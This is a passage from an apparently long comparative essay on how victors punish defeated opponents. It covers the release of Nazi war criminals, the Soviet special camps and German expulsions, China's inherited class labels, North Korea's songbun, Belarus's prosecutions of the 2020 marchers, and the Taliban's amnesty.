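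France did much the same with Karl Oberg and Helmut Knochen, who had commanded the SS and German police there and organised the deportation of Jews. A French military court condemned them to death in 1954, but successive presidents commuted the sentences and then released the men. JTA's *Two Ex-Nazis Responsible for Killing 100,000 Jews Freed in France* mentions a suspicion that the first commutation was meant to please West Germany, although the German government had never officially asked for it.

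### Harsher punishment in the same years

Germans suffered much more in the east. Between 1945 and 1950 the Soviet secret police held about 123,000 Germans in "special camps", some on the sites of Nazi concentration camps such as Buchenwald and Sachsenhausen. Most had no trial. The prisoners included minor Nazi Party officials and people the police merely suspected of opposing the occupation. By the Soviet count about 43,000 died, mainly of hunger and disease. The police cut prisoners off from their families and often did not report deaths, which is one of the signs of retribution. But the camps began as a way to secure the army's rear, and most of the deaths came from a failure to feed prisoners in a hungry country. The police freed about 28,000 people in 1948 and closed the last camps in 1950.

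According to Pendas (2020), East German courts also convicted more Nazis than West German courts and gave them stricter sentences, and these trials helped the new dictatorship claim legitimacy. In the west, lawyers defended former Nazis by appealing to liberal rights. Pendas argues that this let the guilty go free but also strengthened democracy.

The largest punishment was the expulsion of Germans from eastern Europe for being German. More than 12 million fled or were driven out between 1944 and 1950, chiefly from Czechoslovakia and from lands that Poland had taken over. West German officials once estimated that two million died, but many historians now accept a figure of about half a million. Soldiers and militias drove out the first groups with great violence in the spring and summer of 1945. The Allied leaders at Potsdam then approved the removal of those who remained, on condition that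 it was "orderly and humane". Czechoslovakia exempted Germans who could prove that they had resisted the Nazis, which put the burden of proof on the accused, as the denazification tribunals did. In May 1946 its parliament legalised acts of "just reprisal" committed up to October 1945, much as Franco had legalised his supporters' crimes.

Expulsion also had practical advantages. It freed land and houses for settlers, and it removed a minority that Hitler had used as a pretext for invasion. It cost the governments that ordered it little, because the occupying powers in Germany had to house and feed the people who arrived. California's counties likewise sent more young people to prison when the state paid for it. Expulsion was also harder to reverse than imprisonment, because by 1950 other families were living in the expelled Germans' homes.

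In France, members of the Resistance and others killed about 9,000 suspected collaborators without a proper trial, most of them before or during the liberation in 1944. Once the new government was in control, its courts condemned nearly 7,000 people to death, more than half of them in their absence, and the state executed about 1,500 after trials of various kinds. French prisons held some 40,000 collaborators at the end of 1945. Parliament passed amnesties in 1951 and 1953, and by 1956 fewer than a hundred were still in prison.

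### Elster's account of fading anger

*Closing the Books* (2004), by the political theorist Jon Elster, compares how some thirty societies dealt with fallen regimes, from ancient Athens to eastern Europe after communism. Elster attributes the severity of their punishments to economic and political constraints, party politics, and the emotions that make people want retribution. Anger and indignation are intense at first but usually fade, so he pays attention to delays.

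The first delay is the time between the crimes and the fall of the regime. When communism collapsed in 1989, its worst killings in eastern Europe were more than thirty years old, and few people demanded trials. In 1945 the crimes were recent. The second delay is the time between the fall of the regime and the verdict. In the western European countries that Germany had occupied, courts gave milder sentences to people they tried later, even for similar crimes. A collaborator who hid for two years, or whose case took two years to prepare, therefore had a better chance of surviving.

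The second pattern may have causes other than fading anger. The first executions may have satisfied the public, as revenge sometimes satisfies an individual. Courts may have learned more about the pressures that collaborators had been under. Governments also had growing incentives to reunite the country and win the votes of the accused and their families.

The Landsberg cases remove one of these complications, because Clay and McCloy reviewed the sentences of the same men for the same crimes. McCloy, who reviewed them second, was far more lenient. This does not show that anger had faded, because he and Clay were different people with different instructions, and the Cold War had intensified between the two reviews.

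### Three causes of leniency

The victors' anger had not entirely faded when they released the prisoners. The British attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, condemned McCloy's decisions in 1951, and Clement Attlee and Churchill attacked the release of Krupp in Parliament. Veterans and senators in the United States were furious when the board freed Sepp Dietrich, who had commanded the SS units involved at Malmedy, in 1955. The American government released prisoners quietly because it knew that some of its citizens were still angry. Most people no longer followed the cases, and their anger had probably faded. That made the policy possible, but it does not explain why officials worked so hard to free the prisoners.

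The practical burden of punishing explains the failure of denazification much better than it explains leniency at Landsberg. A programme that had to examine 3.4 million people by hand, with tribunals full of part-time judges, was bound to rush or stop. It also kept teachers, engineers and officials out of work while the country was in ruins. At Landsberg, the United States held only 431 war criminals in October 1953, and feeding them was a trivial expense.

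The Americans lost German goodwill by keeping those prisoners. Veterans' groups collected more than two million signatures for a petition saying that no German could be expected to put on a uniform until the question of the "war criminals" was settled. Adenauer made the prisoners' release a condition of a German contribution to western defence. Of the three causes, the need for Germans against the Soviet Union best explains the speed of the releases after 1950. It cannot explain Roosevelt's retreat in 1944, and it explains little of France's amnesties for its collaborators.

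If investigating and imprisoning people had cost nothing, denazification would probably have reached many more people, because the Americans would not have needed to amnesty 2.5 million of them without hearing their cases. They would still have released the prisoners at Landsberg, because they needed German soldiers. If they had also had no need for the Germans, only fading anger and legal scruples would have limited punishment.

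Moral objections had stopped the planned firing squads in 1944, but as McCloy's critics pointed out, they did not require anyone to shorten a lawful sentence. Fading anger is also a weak reason to release prisoners, because they stay in prison unless someone acts to free them. Phenix's memorandum shows what indifference alone would have produced. Without a political reason to release them, the men serving life at Landsberg might have stayed there until they died.

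### Why Hess stayed in Spandau

Rudolf Hess and six others imprisoned by the main Nuremberg court served their time at Spandau in Berlin. Heller explains that the court's charter gave the four Allies joint power to reduce their sentences, so any one of them could block a release. At Landsberg, McCloy had freed prisoners without asking anyone else, although one army lawyer had warned that he needed British and French agreement.

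The Soviet Union did agree to release three sick or elderly men early: Konstantin von Neurath in 1954, Erich Raeder in 1955 and Walther Funk in 1957. Raeder and Funk were serving life sentences, like Hess. But other prisoners remained each time, so Moscow could agree to the releases and keep its presence in West Berlin. When Albert Speer and Baldur von Schirach finished their twenty-year terms in 1966, Hess was the only prisoner left, and freeing him would have closed the prison.

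Soviet leaders also had a particular grievance against Hess. They suspected that he had flown to Britain in 1941 to arrange a peace that would leave Germany free to attack them, and the Soviet judge at Nuremberg had dissented from the life sentence because he wanted Hess executed. This is evidence of retribution that had lasted more than forty years by the time Hess killed himself. It does not contradict Elster, since officials did not have to be angry to keep refusing to free Hess in the 1980s.

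The western governments could have released Hess during a month when their own soldiers guarded the prison, but they feared this would weaken their position in Berlin. So he stayed in prison for 29 years after the Americans released Ott, Biberstein and Sandberger.

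## Inherited guilt: class labels in China and songbun in North Korea

The communist governments of China and North Korea punished the children and grandchildren of the people they had defeated, as Sulla had done in Rome. They did this to millions of families and kept files on them, so officials too young to remember the fighting could punish people born after it ended.

The Chinese Communist Party won a civil war against the Nationalists in 1949, and the Nationalist leaders fled to Taiwan. In Korea, Japanese rule ended in 1945 and the Soviet Union occupied the north, where Kim Il-sung took power. Kim failed to conquer the south in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, so he could punish only enemies inside his own country, including landowners, people who had served the Japanese, and rival communists.

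### How China assigned the labels

Treiman and Walder explain in *The Impact of Class Labels on Life Chances in China* (2018) that the Communist Party gave each family a class label in the early 1950s. The party based the label on how the male head of the household had made his living in the three years before the Communist victory, and on which side he had taken. Descendants in the male line inherited it, even if they grew up poor after the party had seized the family's land.

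Beijing Review (1980), a government magazine, describes how this worked in Tiangezhuang, a village near Beijing with about 230 households:

1. In 1949 the county sent a land reform team, and the poorer villagers formed a peasant association.
2. The association sorted the households. Landlords lived mainly on rent, while rich peasants did some of the farm work themselves but also hired labourers. It found five landlord households and four rich-peasant ones.
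3. When a woman from the main landlord family resisted, the association held "struggle meetings", at which villagers accused her to her face until the landlords handed over their title deeds and spare tools.
4. The villagers burned the deeds and shared out the land, about a third of a hectare per person. The landlords received a share too.

In 1952 the authorities executed a landlord who had commanded the local armed guard and, according to the magazine, had plotted an uprising. The other landlords had lost their wealth and power by then, but they kept the label. Groups of about ten poorer households watched each of them. They could not vote and had to do collective labour, though for the same pay as everyone else. They attended a monthly evening meeting where officials praised or criticised their behaviour. Villagers could recommend removing a label after years of good conduct, but the county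 had to agree.

In Chinese cities, people had to write accounts of their own and their parents' jobs and politics, which officials put into personnel files. Loyalty counted for more than wealth in deciding a person's label. A rich man's son who had joined the Communists before 1949 was labelled "revolutionary", as were many party leaders from prosperous rural families. A poor man who had joined the Nationalist army became a class enemy. The labels punished people for supporting the losing side, and also for having lived on rent or hired labour, which had been lawful.

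### What a label did

Treiman and Walder measured the effects of class labels with a 1996 survey of 6,090 adults across China. They grouped the labels into four categories. The "revolutionary" category covered the families of early party members and Red Army soldiers. The "bad" category covered landlords, rich peasants, capitalists and Nationalists, along with people the party had condemned for political or criminal offences.

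| | Revolutionary | Worker or poor peasant | Middle | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults in 1996 | 1.5% | 83.7% | 11.2% | 3.6% |
| Entered an academic high school, among those who finished junior high | 69% | 31% | 32% | 24% |
| Joined the Communist Party | 20% | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| Became an official or manager | 12.5% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Became a professional | 29% | 9% | 18% | 12% |

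When Treiman and Walder compared people with similar parents, schooling and careers, a bad class label cut the odds of becoming an official, or of joining the party, to a little over a third of those for someone from a worker or poor-peasant family. Without those adjustments, people from bad families became officials about as often as people from worker and poor-peasant families, even though their parents tended to be better educated, which should have put them ahead. The sample included only 201 people from bad families, so these estimates are rough.

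The label did the most harm where people needed the state's trust. Families with bad labels had higher incomes in 1996 than worker and poor-peasant families, and Treiman and Walder suggest this is because parents had passed on the skills and ambition that once made them prosperous. The label also exposed people to political campaigns. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, when Mao Zedong urged the young to attack supposed enemies of socialism, the government sent many young people from the cities to work in the countryside, and it sent those from families with bad labels at much higher rates than others.

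A label could also keep a man from marrying. Wang Guangfu, a landlord's son whom Beijing Review interviewed, was born shortly before his village's land reform. At 32 he still could not find anyone willing to marry him.

### How many people still had labels in 1979

The CCP Central Committee's *Resolution of the CCP CC concerning the removal of class-status labels*, dated 11 January 1979, covered landlords, rich peasants and the status of their children. Beijing Review reports that more than 4 million people in the countryside were still officially classed as landlords or rich peasants at the end of 1978, and about 50,000 a year later.

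The 4 million apparently did not include children and grandchildren. Tiangezhuang had nine landlord and rich-peasant households in 1949, but in early 1979 it counted only three landlords and three rich peasants, because most of the others had died. Many more people lived with an inherited label. If 3.6 per cent of China's more than 900 million people had a bad label, as in the 1996 survey, the total would be about 30 million. This estimate is rough because it includes the families of capitalists and political offenders, and because some people in the survey may have hidden a bad label.

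In Tiangezhuang, labels were removed only after officials had checked the files, the labelled people had described how they had reformed, and their neighbours had voted. Two of the labelled people had stopped turning up for collective labour, but the villagers decided that they were old and unfit rather than disloyal, and everyone's label was removed.

The rest of the system took longer to disappear. The CCP Central Committee General Office's *A report for instruction concerning the removal of the political labels* (1983) dealt with people who still belonged to the "four categories" of landlords, rich peasants, counter-revolutionaries and "bad elements". Labels stayed in the household registers, and middle schools kept asking new pupils for them until 1987. Treiman and Walder found that people from bad families were no longer at a disadvantage in entering junior high school after 1979, but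 found no sign that their disadvantage in gaining party membership or official posts had shrunk. The sample included so few people from bad families that the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

### How North Korea sorted its families

North Koreans call a family's political standing its songbun, from a word meaning "ingredients". Collins (2012), in *Marked for Life*, describes the system from interviews with more than 75 refugees and a 1993 police manual on investigating people's backgrounds. The government built it in stages:

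- In 1946 Kim's provisional government took land and businesses from their owners, purged officials who had worked for the Japanese, and began registering citizens.
- In 1957, while Kim was purging his rivals, the ruling party ordered a search for counter-revolutionaries. Officials sorted the population into "core", "wavering" and "hostile" classes, and a cabinet decree sent many hostile families to remote regions.
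- From 1966 to 1970 officials registered everyone again and divided the three classes into 51 categories.
- In 1983 and 1984 they used the renewal of identity cards to check families' backgrounds once more.

The highest songbun went to the families of guerrillas who had fought the Japanese alongside Kim. The core class also included the families of soldiers who died in the Korean War. The lowest class included landowners' families, Catholics, Buddhists and people who had helped the South during the war.

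Kim Il Sung said in 1958 that 25 per cent of the population was core, 55 per cent wavering and 20 per cent hostile. A South Korean estimate from 2009 gives 28, 45 and 27 per cent. The hostile class therefore does not seem to have shrunk as the wartime generation died, although the boundaries have changed and both sets of figures are hard to check.

### What songbun decides

The police keep a file on every North Korean from the age of 17 and update it every two years. The file goes to the university, army unit or workplace the person joins, and managers consult it before promoting anyone. People normally cannot see or correct their own files. One man learned from a friendly security official that he was in category 43, the families of prisoners of war, which explained why he was working in a mine instead of studying.

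Another prisoner of war, a South Korean whom the North never sent home, worked in a coal mine for 40 years. The state barred his sons from the army and from university, and his daughters could not marry men of good songbun. One son asked him, "Why are we even born?" His grandsons could not join the army or go to university either.

Songbun also affects where people live and how courts treat them. Ordinary people of low or middling songbun cannot live in Pyongyang, the capital, where shops and hospitals are better. Judges and police assume that a person from a loyal family meant no harm and punish someone from a disloyal family more severely for the same offence.

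The evidence that songbun affected who went hungry is weaker. In the foreword to Collins's report, Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, compares the sizes of the three classes with the results of a 1998 survey of children's nutrition after a famine. He says 32 per cent were well nourished, 62 per cent moderately malnourished and 16 per cent severely malnourished, and suggests that songbun may have determined who starved. These figures add up to 110 per cent, and even if they were right, similar sizes would not show that the classes and the nutrition groups contained the same people. But the state rationed food by rank for decades, and food was better in the capital than elsewhere, so low songbun probably did make hunger more likely.

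### Three generations in the camps

Songbun can fall much faster than it can rise. According to Collins, when someone commits a political crime, the state imprisons three generations of the family along with the offender. North Koreans call this guilt by association.

Kang Chol-hwan was nine in August 1977 when the security police took his family to the Yodok prison camp, saying his grandfather had committed treason. His grandfather had given the North Korean state much of the money he made in Japan, and his grandmother held a senior position, but the family's excellent songbun did not protect them. The police arrested Kim Hye-sook's family in 1970 and came for her five years later. She remained in a camp until 2001 and learned only after her release that she had been imprisoned because her grandfather had moved to South Korea during the war.

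Punishing relatives can deter someone who would risk his own life to escape but not his children's, and it can keep a family from avenging an executed father. But Kim Hye-sook's grandfather had left almost twenty years before the arrests, and nobody told her why she was being punished, so she could not learn a lesson from it. The government also denies that the camps exist. That secrecy is only weak evidence of retribution, because North Koreans know that whole families disappear and can guess why, much as people in occupied Europe knew about the arrests under the Night and Fog decree.

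North Korea's political prison camps date from the late 1950s, and the inmates of two early ones included the families of former landowners and of people who had worked for the Japanese. Around 2013, outside estimates put the number of prisoners at 80,000 to 130,000, down from 150,000 to 200,000 in earlier estimates. The number fell partly because the government had released most of the prisoners from one large camp by 2006, but also because many prisoners died of hunger, disease and overwork, and camp rules generally forbade them to have children.

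### Money and bribes

The state's ration system collapsed during the famine of the 1990s, and North Koreans survived by trading in private markets. People with money could then buy food, better medical care and sometimes a university place, whatever their songbun. One man's sister received 13 years in prison after the authorities caught her with a Bible, and he paid a large bribe to free her after three years.

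Some analysts conclude that wealth has replaced songbun. Collins disagrees, pointing out that people with high songbun still decide who gets what and collect the bribes. Among the refugees, younger ones tended to think songbun mattered less, while those in their late thirties and older insisted it still mattered. The young may have seen a real change, or they may have left before songbun kept them from a promotion. The man whose family had moved from Japan said that they had to bribe officials for everything, but that the most senior ones refused their money because of their origins.

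By 2014 songbun seemed to matter most at the very top and bottom of society. Collins's later study comparing songbun with apartheid, also published by the American human rights group HRNK (2021), treated songbun as still in force. North Korea does not let outsiders inspect its files, so nobody can say precisely how much money has weakened songbun since then.

### Why the labels lasted longer than the people who had fought

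The Chinese evidence counts against hatred of the old enemy as the reason. Wang Guangfu married soon after his father lost the landlord label, and his production team elected him deputy leader. In his county, more than 50 children of former landlords and rich peasants found spouses within months. Villagers might have voted to remove the labels because the party expected it, but nobody had to marry into these families. Before 1979, therefore, people were probably reluctant to marry them because they feared what the label would do to a couple and their children. Beijing Review chose its examples to show the policy's success, so they may not be typical.

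Hatred may last longer in North Korea, where the state teaches children to hate Japan, the United States and South Korea. Chiba Yumiko, whose family had moved there from Japan, recalled that teachers and classmates tore her Japanese clothes. People who see a family as a single unit may also find it easy to blame relatives, as in the experiments on close-knit groups.

Administrative habit explains more of why the labels lasted so long. A file lets an official punish someone without a personal grievance. An officer who lets a person of low songbun travel abroad will be in trouble if that person does not come back, but risks nothing by refusing. Files are also hard to correct. One family found two lines in a son's file about an uncle sent to a political prison camp for criticising Kim Jong-il, Kim Il-sung's son and successor. They discussed paying a police official to delete the lines, but decided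 against it because relatives' files refer to one another and a comparison could have exposed the change. The state has since put songbun data into computers.

Files also reduce the resources a state needs to punish people. Franco had to feed his prisoners, and the Americans needed thousands of staff to judge former Nazis, but a university that rejects a landlord's grandson just admits someone else. The state loses the talents of the people it rejects, although North Korea gains workers for its mines and farms. Officials can choose not to use the files, however. The Soviet Union created similar class categories in the 1920s but had largely stopped using them by the mid-1930s because they were unworkable. In China, officials kept the labels on record after the party had told them to stop discriminating.

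China's leaders also used the labelled families as scapegoats. Treiman and Walder note that officials emphasised labels most during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous drive to industrialise in 1958 to 1960, and during the Cultural Revolution, and were less strict in the early 1960s. Steady hatred would not explain why treatment changed with the party's campaigns. Because of the files, local officials already had a list whenever leaders wanted enemies to denounce.

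Finally, the labels rewarded loyal families. People from revolutionary families were five times as likely as those from worker and poor-peasant families to become officials. Critics in China complained as early as the 1950s that the labels were a form of party patronage. In North Korea the core class dominates the government, the army and the security police, and each family the state excludes leaves more positions for the rest. Rewards best explain why influential people defended the labels, and administrative habit explains why the punishment took so little effort. People could act from either motive without believing that a landlord's grandson deserved to suffer, although official propaganda encouraged that belief.

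### Why China stopped and North Korea has not

After Mao died in 1976, China's new leaders had good reasons to end the labels. The Cultural Revolution had turned campaigns against class enemies on the party itself, and most of the officials it purged had probably come from revolutionary families. The new leaders also wanted economic growth and political calm, and thought that millions of resentful people stood in the way of both. In 1979 Hua Guofeng, Mao's successor, declared that landlords and rich peasants no longer existed as classes, so the party could present the change as a result of its victory without admitting that the labels had been unjust. He added that other class enemies would remain for a long time.

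The winners also lost little from the change, because they no longer needed the state to hold back the landlords' grandchildren. Treiman and Walder found that people from revolutionary families kept their lead after 1979, largely through their parents' education and party membership.

North Korea has had no such break with its founder. Kim Jong-il succeeded his father, and his son Kim Jong-un took over in 2011. Collins argues that any change to songbun would threaten the elite on whom each new ruler depends. Rivalry with South Korea gives the rulers another reason to distrust people with relatives there. But China dropped its labels while the Nationalists still ruled Taiwan, so a surviving rival does not by itself explain why North Korea kept songbun. The Kims also claim power by descent. Kim Jong-un's claim rests on what his grandfather did in the 1930s and 1940s, and he would weaken it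 by declaring that a grandfather's conduct no longer matters.

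## Belarus since 2020: arrests from old photographs, messages and donations

In Belarus, the security services have built many of their cases from the targets' own photographs, messages and payments, sometimes years old, whereas the labels in China and North Korea rested on what officials had recorded about a family.

Alexander Lukashenko has ruled Belarus since 1994. In August 2020 he claimed about 80 per cent of the vote in an election that his opponents and most Western governments called rigged. Crowds of more than 100,000 marched through Minsk on several Sundays. Police beat and arrested thousands of people, Russia backed Lukashenko, and the large marches ended by winter. He had defeated the protest movement, but he depended on Russia, and Western sanctions hurt Belarusian exports.

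Arrests continued long after the 2020 marches. Courts convicted at least 643 people in 2025 under Article 342 of the criminal code, which covers protests, according to *Protesters*, part of a survey by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Taking part in the 2020 marches was still one of the most common grounds for prosecution in the summer of 2025.

### How the police find someone who marched in 2020

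The government does not answer UN investigators or let them in, so most of the evidence comes from former prisoners, court papers and rights groups. It describes a process with six parts, though not every case includes all of them:

1. Officers collect pictures. The police photographed the marches, journalists filmed them, and marchers posted their own videos.
2. Software compares faces and number plates. The interior ministry said in March 2025 that 60,000 cameras could recognise both, according to EUAA's *Operational methods and surveillance*. Officers also ask the public. In July 2025, Telegram channels close to the state published pictures of the 2020 marches in four towns and asked readers to name the people in them.
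3. Phone companies' billing records place a person near a march. Prosecutors have used these as proof even without a picture.
4. Officers search the suspect's home and phone. They have used threats and violence to make people unlock their phones, and have recovered deleted photographs and conversations. The person's chats and subscriptions can then support further charges.
5. The KGB, as the Belarusian secret police are still called, looks for transfers to banned organisations.
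6. Officials keep what they have found. Human Constanta, a Belarusian rights group, told the EU agency that the police were now unlikely to open a case only because someone had marched in 2020, but that they might do so if they found something else.

Nobody outside the security services knows how many cases began with a face match and how many with an informer.

A single breach can expose hundreds of people. Dissidentby and Human Constanta's *From Streets to Screens* (2025) describes how, in February 2025, the security services got into the chats of Belaruski Hajun, a project that collected reports of Russian military movements in Belarus, and into the chatbot that received the reports. Courts have since convicted at least 122 people. Most were charged with assisting extremist activity and received three to five years in prison or up to four years of restricted freedom.

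Officers also plant evidence. They have used detainees' phones to subscribe to banned channels or start a chat with an opposition chatbot, and have built fake chatbots to collect the names of people who wrote to them. A court that treats such records as proof can convict someone who did nothing.

### Numbers, charges and sentences

Dissidentby, which documents political cases, has counted new prosecutions and releases for each year.

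| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New political prosecutions | 190 | 1,595 | 2,363 | 1,582 | 1,761 | 1,346 | 314 |
| Releases | 0 | 75 | 258 | 618 | 813 | 606 | 309 |

Prosecutions peaked in 2022, well after the marches. In 2024 the authorities began hiding information about hearings and verdicts, so the later figures are too low and the apparent decline may not be real. Viasna, a Belarusian human rights centre, counts differently. It had recorded at least 10,058 political prosecutions and 8,696 convictions since 2020 by the end of August 2026, according to Reform.news' *Viasna*.

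The number of political prisoners fell in 2026 and then rose again. Viasna counted 1,131 at the end of 2025. After a large pardon in March, there were 841 on 21 May, according to Reform.news' *841 Political Prisoners Remain Behind Bars in Belarus* (2026). Pozirk's *Rights groups name 11 new political prisoners as repression continues unabated* (2026) gives 912 for mid-September. In November, Viasna did not know where 139 of the prisoners were. They made up 15.7 per cent of all political prisoners, which implies a total of about 885.

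Courts convicted 1,254 people on political charges in 2025 and sentenced 555 to home confinement, 306 to prison and 42 to open institutions, according to Pozirk's *Rights group reports more than 1,250 political convictions in 2025* (2025). Taking part in a protest carries up to three years. Judges almost always send people to prison for insulting the president, but often give restricted freedom for insulting other officials. The longest sentences go to people whom the state links to organised resistance. In October 2026 a court gave three men between 17 and 25 years in a case concerning BYPOL, a group of former security officers who oppose Lukashenko, as Radio Svoboda's *У Білорусі трьох фігурантів «справи BYPOL» засудили* reports.

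Some arrests over online comments have come very quickly and others very late. In September 2021 Andrei Zeltser, an IT worker, shot and killed a KGB officer during a raid on his flat, and other officers killed him. Prosecutors opened at least 135 cases over comments about the deaths. In many of them, the commenter was arrested less than a day after posting. But the arrests continued until 2024 and included people who had returned from living abroad.

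### Donations before and after a ban

Aliaksandr Ziyazedinau, an IT specialist, gave money to BYPOL in May 2021. The government labelled BYPOL extremist that November, and in 2022 a court sentenced him to three years for the donation. The government then labelled BYPOL terrorist as well, and in 2024 a court added nine years.

A woman was sentenced to three years for trying to send $16.17 to a regiment of Belarusian volunteers fighting for Ukraine, although her bank had returned the money. She argued that the regiment was not yet on the list of extremist groups when she made the payment. The court replied that information on the internet already showed its "destructive nature".

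The KGB has also offered donors a way to avoid prosecution. Its officers summon them, press them to admit guilt and suggest that they "compensate the damage", usually by paying ten times what they gave. No formal document covers these payments. Some who paid later went to prison for the same donation.

Russia also prosecutes small donors, but it has been more careful about when the donations were made. In June 2021 a Moscow court declared the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation extremist, and the ban took effect on 4 August, when an appeal failed. The foundation opened a new donation page the next day. Some supporters signed up for monthly payments of a few hundred roubles, and investigators later traced them through bank records. In the cases that became public, the charges concerned payments made after 4 August, although the arrests sometimes came three or four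 years later. Financing extremism carries a heavy fine or three to eight years in prison.

Russians who had donated only before the ban generally escaped prosecution. However, a law that President Vladimir Putin signed days before the June ruling barred people from standing for election for three years if they had supported an organisation in the year before a court banned it. Russia punished earlier donations retroactively but lightly, whereas Belarus imprisoned people for them. The Russian police had the same kind of bank records and could have found the earlier donors just as easily, so the law, rather than a lack of information, protected them from prosecution.

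### Selling prisoners

In 2025 Belarus released and expelled 192 people in four groups after talks with the United States. At least 162 of them had been in prison for political reasons, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Situation of human rights in Belarus* (2026), a report by three independent experts. Masked KGB officers drove the first three groups to the Lithuanian border, often keeping them handcuffed with bags over their heads. One man thought he was on his way to be executed. Most had neither asked for a pardon nor agreed to leave. Opposition politician Mikalai Statkevich, 69, got off the bus on the way to the border, and the police took him back to prison.

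In September 2026 Belarus freed another 25 prisoners in exchange for the US lifting sanctions on two companies, according to RFE/RL's *Belarus Releases 25 Prisoners After Lukashenko's Latest Talks With US Envoy Coale*. Days later it pardoned 13 more, and Lrytas' *Baltarusija suteikė malonę 13-ai politinių kalinių* (2026) reports that President Trump was preparing a large purchase of Belarusian potash. The American envoy, John Coale, claimed that 700 to 800 people had been freed through these talks, although he and others had earlier put the number at 500.

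Lukashenko is evidently willing to exchange prisoners for sanctions relief, which a victor who cared only about making his enemies suffer would not do. Once the United States offered relief, keeping prisoners meant giving it up. The western Allies faced a similar choice when they wanted German soldiers more than they wanted to keep the men in Landsberg, but Lukashenko can arrest more people. In 2025 about 360 political prisoners received pardons, but at least 509 people went to prison on political charges, according to Pozirk's *Viasna* (2025). Rights groups recognised another 362 political prisoners between the March 2026 pardon and mid-September, though some of them may have been in prison already. In *The Belarus bargaining trap*, Baradzin (2026) warns against being fooled by the releases. Granting sanctions relief in return for prisoners frees people, but it also gives the government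 a reason to hold some in reserve.

The terms of the pardons are harder to explain as business. The 15 people Lukashenko pardoned on 24 September had all asked for pardons, admitted guilt and expressed remorse, according to the state news agency quoted in Meduza's *Alexander Lukashenko pardons another 15 people* (2026). The UN experts found that officials pressed prisoners to make such requests and put many who refused in punishment cells. In Gollwitzer and Denzler's experiment, revenge satisfied people most when the offender showed that he understood the reason for it, and Lukashenko's officials may want the same satisfaction. But signed confessions are also useful to Lukashenko because he denies that there is any political persecution in Belarus, as Radio Svoboda's *Ще 362 людей у Білорусі визнали політв’язнями* reports.

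### The Taliban's amnesty

In August 2021, two days after capturing Kabul, the Taliban promised a general amnesty to people who had worked for the fallen Afghan government or its foreign allies. They had also captured many of that government's records, including personnel files, and equipment for reading fingerprints and irises. The government and American forces had used biometric data to identify soldiers, police officers and suspected insurgents.

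In November 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the Taliban had told surrendering soldiers and police to register for letters guaranteeing their safety. Within days, Taliban fighters killed or abducted some of those who registered. They also used the former government's employment records to find people.

The UN mission in Afghanistan recorded at least 800 violations against former officials and members of the armed forces between the Taliban takeover and June 2023. They included at least 218 killings, more than 424 arbitrary arrests and more than 144 cases of torture or ill-treatment. Almost half the killings took place in the first four months. The Taliban's foreign ministry replied that nobody had reported any such cases to it.

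The Afghan army and police had employed hundreds of thousands of people on paper, so the UN's count suggests that most of them survived, even if it missed many killings. As on the Syrian coast, local fighters committed many of the abuses that the leadership had promised would not happen. It is unclear how much biometric data helped them identify people. A former commander told Human Rights Watch that his captors had scanned his eyes and fingerprints, but fighters often knew from neighbours who had served in the police. The records from registration for safety letters more clearly put people in danger, and the victims had come forward to supply that information themselves.

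### What complete records change

Photographs, messages and donation records let a government find far more people than it punishes. About one in 900 of Belarus's nine million inhabitants has faced a political prosecution since 2020. Franco's tribunals, using paper archives and denunciations, prosecuted about one in 110 people in Catalonia under a single law. Spain's rulers had many more enemies and grievances after a civil war, but the comparison shows that better information does not by itself produce wider punishment. The Belarusian police could presumably identify many more of the people who marched in 2020, but the state is short of judges and prison places, and the economy can hardly spare tens of thousands of workers.

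Old photographs, messages and donation records let officials choose a few people to punish from a large pool, and they can pick those who have annoyed them in some other way. Everyone who marched therefore has to behave as if they could be next, although most will never be charged.

People are also less protected by the passing of time, because photographs do not fade as witnesses' memories do, and an officer who was at school in 2020 can use them. The charge of taking part in a protest still lapses after five years, though a further offence interrupts that period. From October to December 2025 courts dropped a growing number of cases for this reason, while others went ahead early in 2026 because the time had not yet run out. In late 2025 the authorities also added at least 33 people to the public list of extremists while noting that the time limit had freed them from liability.

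According to EUAA's *Former political prisoners*, people on that list may be unable to pay for housing through a bank, and employers under official pressure may refuse to hire them. Like low songbun in North Korea, being on the list is a punishment that costs the state almost nothing and has no fixed end.

An amnesty reassures defeated opponents less when the victor has complete records. If the victor keeps every photograph, they have to trust him and his successors for the rest of their lives, whereas if the evidence is poor, those who doubt his promise can still hope that the proof will disappear. Lukashenko has invited exiles to apply to a Return Commission, which he described as made up of "people who have seen what you did in 2020". Applying may also give the authorities an exile's new address and a confession.

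Records could also make a victor more generous. He could pardon thousands of marchers, knowing he could find any of them again if they returned to the streets, and exclude the few who had committed violence. Charles II's Parliament had to bargain over which names to exclude from its pardon. The Belarusian government has enough information for a precise amnesty but has not offered one.

### Retribution or preventing the next protest

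Lukashenko has publicly threatened exiles and remarked on how afraid they are. At a press conference in January 2025, he said he had told intelligence officers to photograph Belarusians protesting abroad, and that the officers now had "complete files of them and all their photos". He added that the officers had hinted to the protesters that their relatives still lived in Belarus. By that August, investigators had identified at least 467 people who had joined rallies abroad, and police had searched relatives' homes in Belarus.

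Deterrence also explains the late arrests well. A crowd protects its members because the police cannot arrest everyone on the day. If people expect arrest years later, a crowd protects them less, and fewer will join the next one. The 2020 marchers had nearly brought Lukashenko down, so he had reason to fear a repeat.

The growing secrecy of the punishments is harder to explain as deterrence. According to rights groups cited in Pozirk's *Rights groups* (2026), the authorities now conceal reprisals deliberately. But Lukashenko also has a reason to hide arrests from the Americans he is bargaining with, and people in Belarus still hear about them from relatives and former prisoners.

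That same month, Lukashenko also said of his opponents, "We must be able to forgive people, but only those who can be forgiven". Prison guards mark political prisoners with yellow tags, deny them the library and parole, and put some in the lowest rank of an informal hierarchy, where they have to clean the toilets. Officials can add new sentences for "malicious disobedience", and often do so weeks before a prisoner is due to leave. The UN experts believe that at least eight prisoners died because the state failed to protect their lives. Some of this cruelty helps officials to extract confessions and recruit informers, but those aims hardly require keeping prisoners out of the library.

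The KGB's treatment of donors is the hardest part to explain as deterrence. A threat works only if people who give in are safer than those who do not, and donors who paid ten times what they had given and still went to prison gained nothing by giving in. The officers may have wanted the money and then another conviction for their statistics, or they may have thought that people who had helped the enemy deserved more punishment.

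## What the cases share and where they differ

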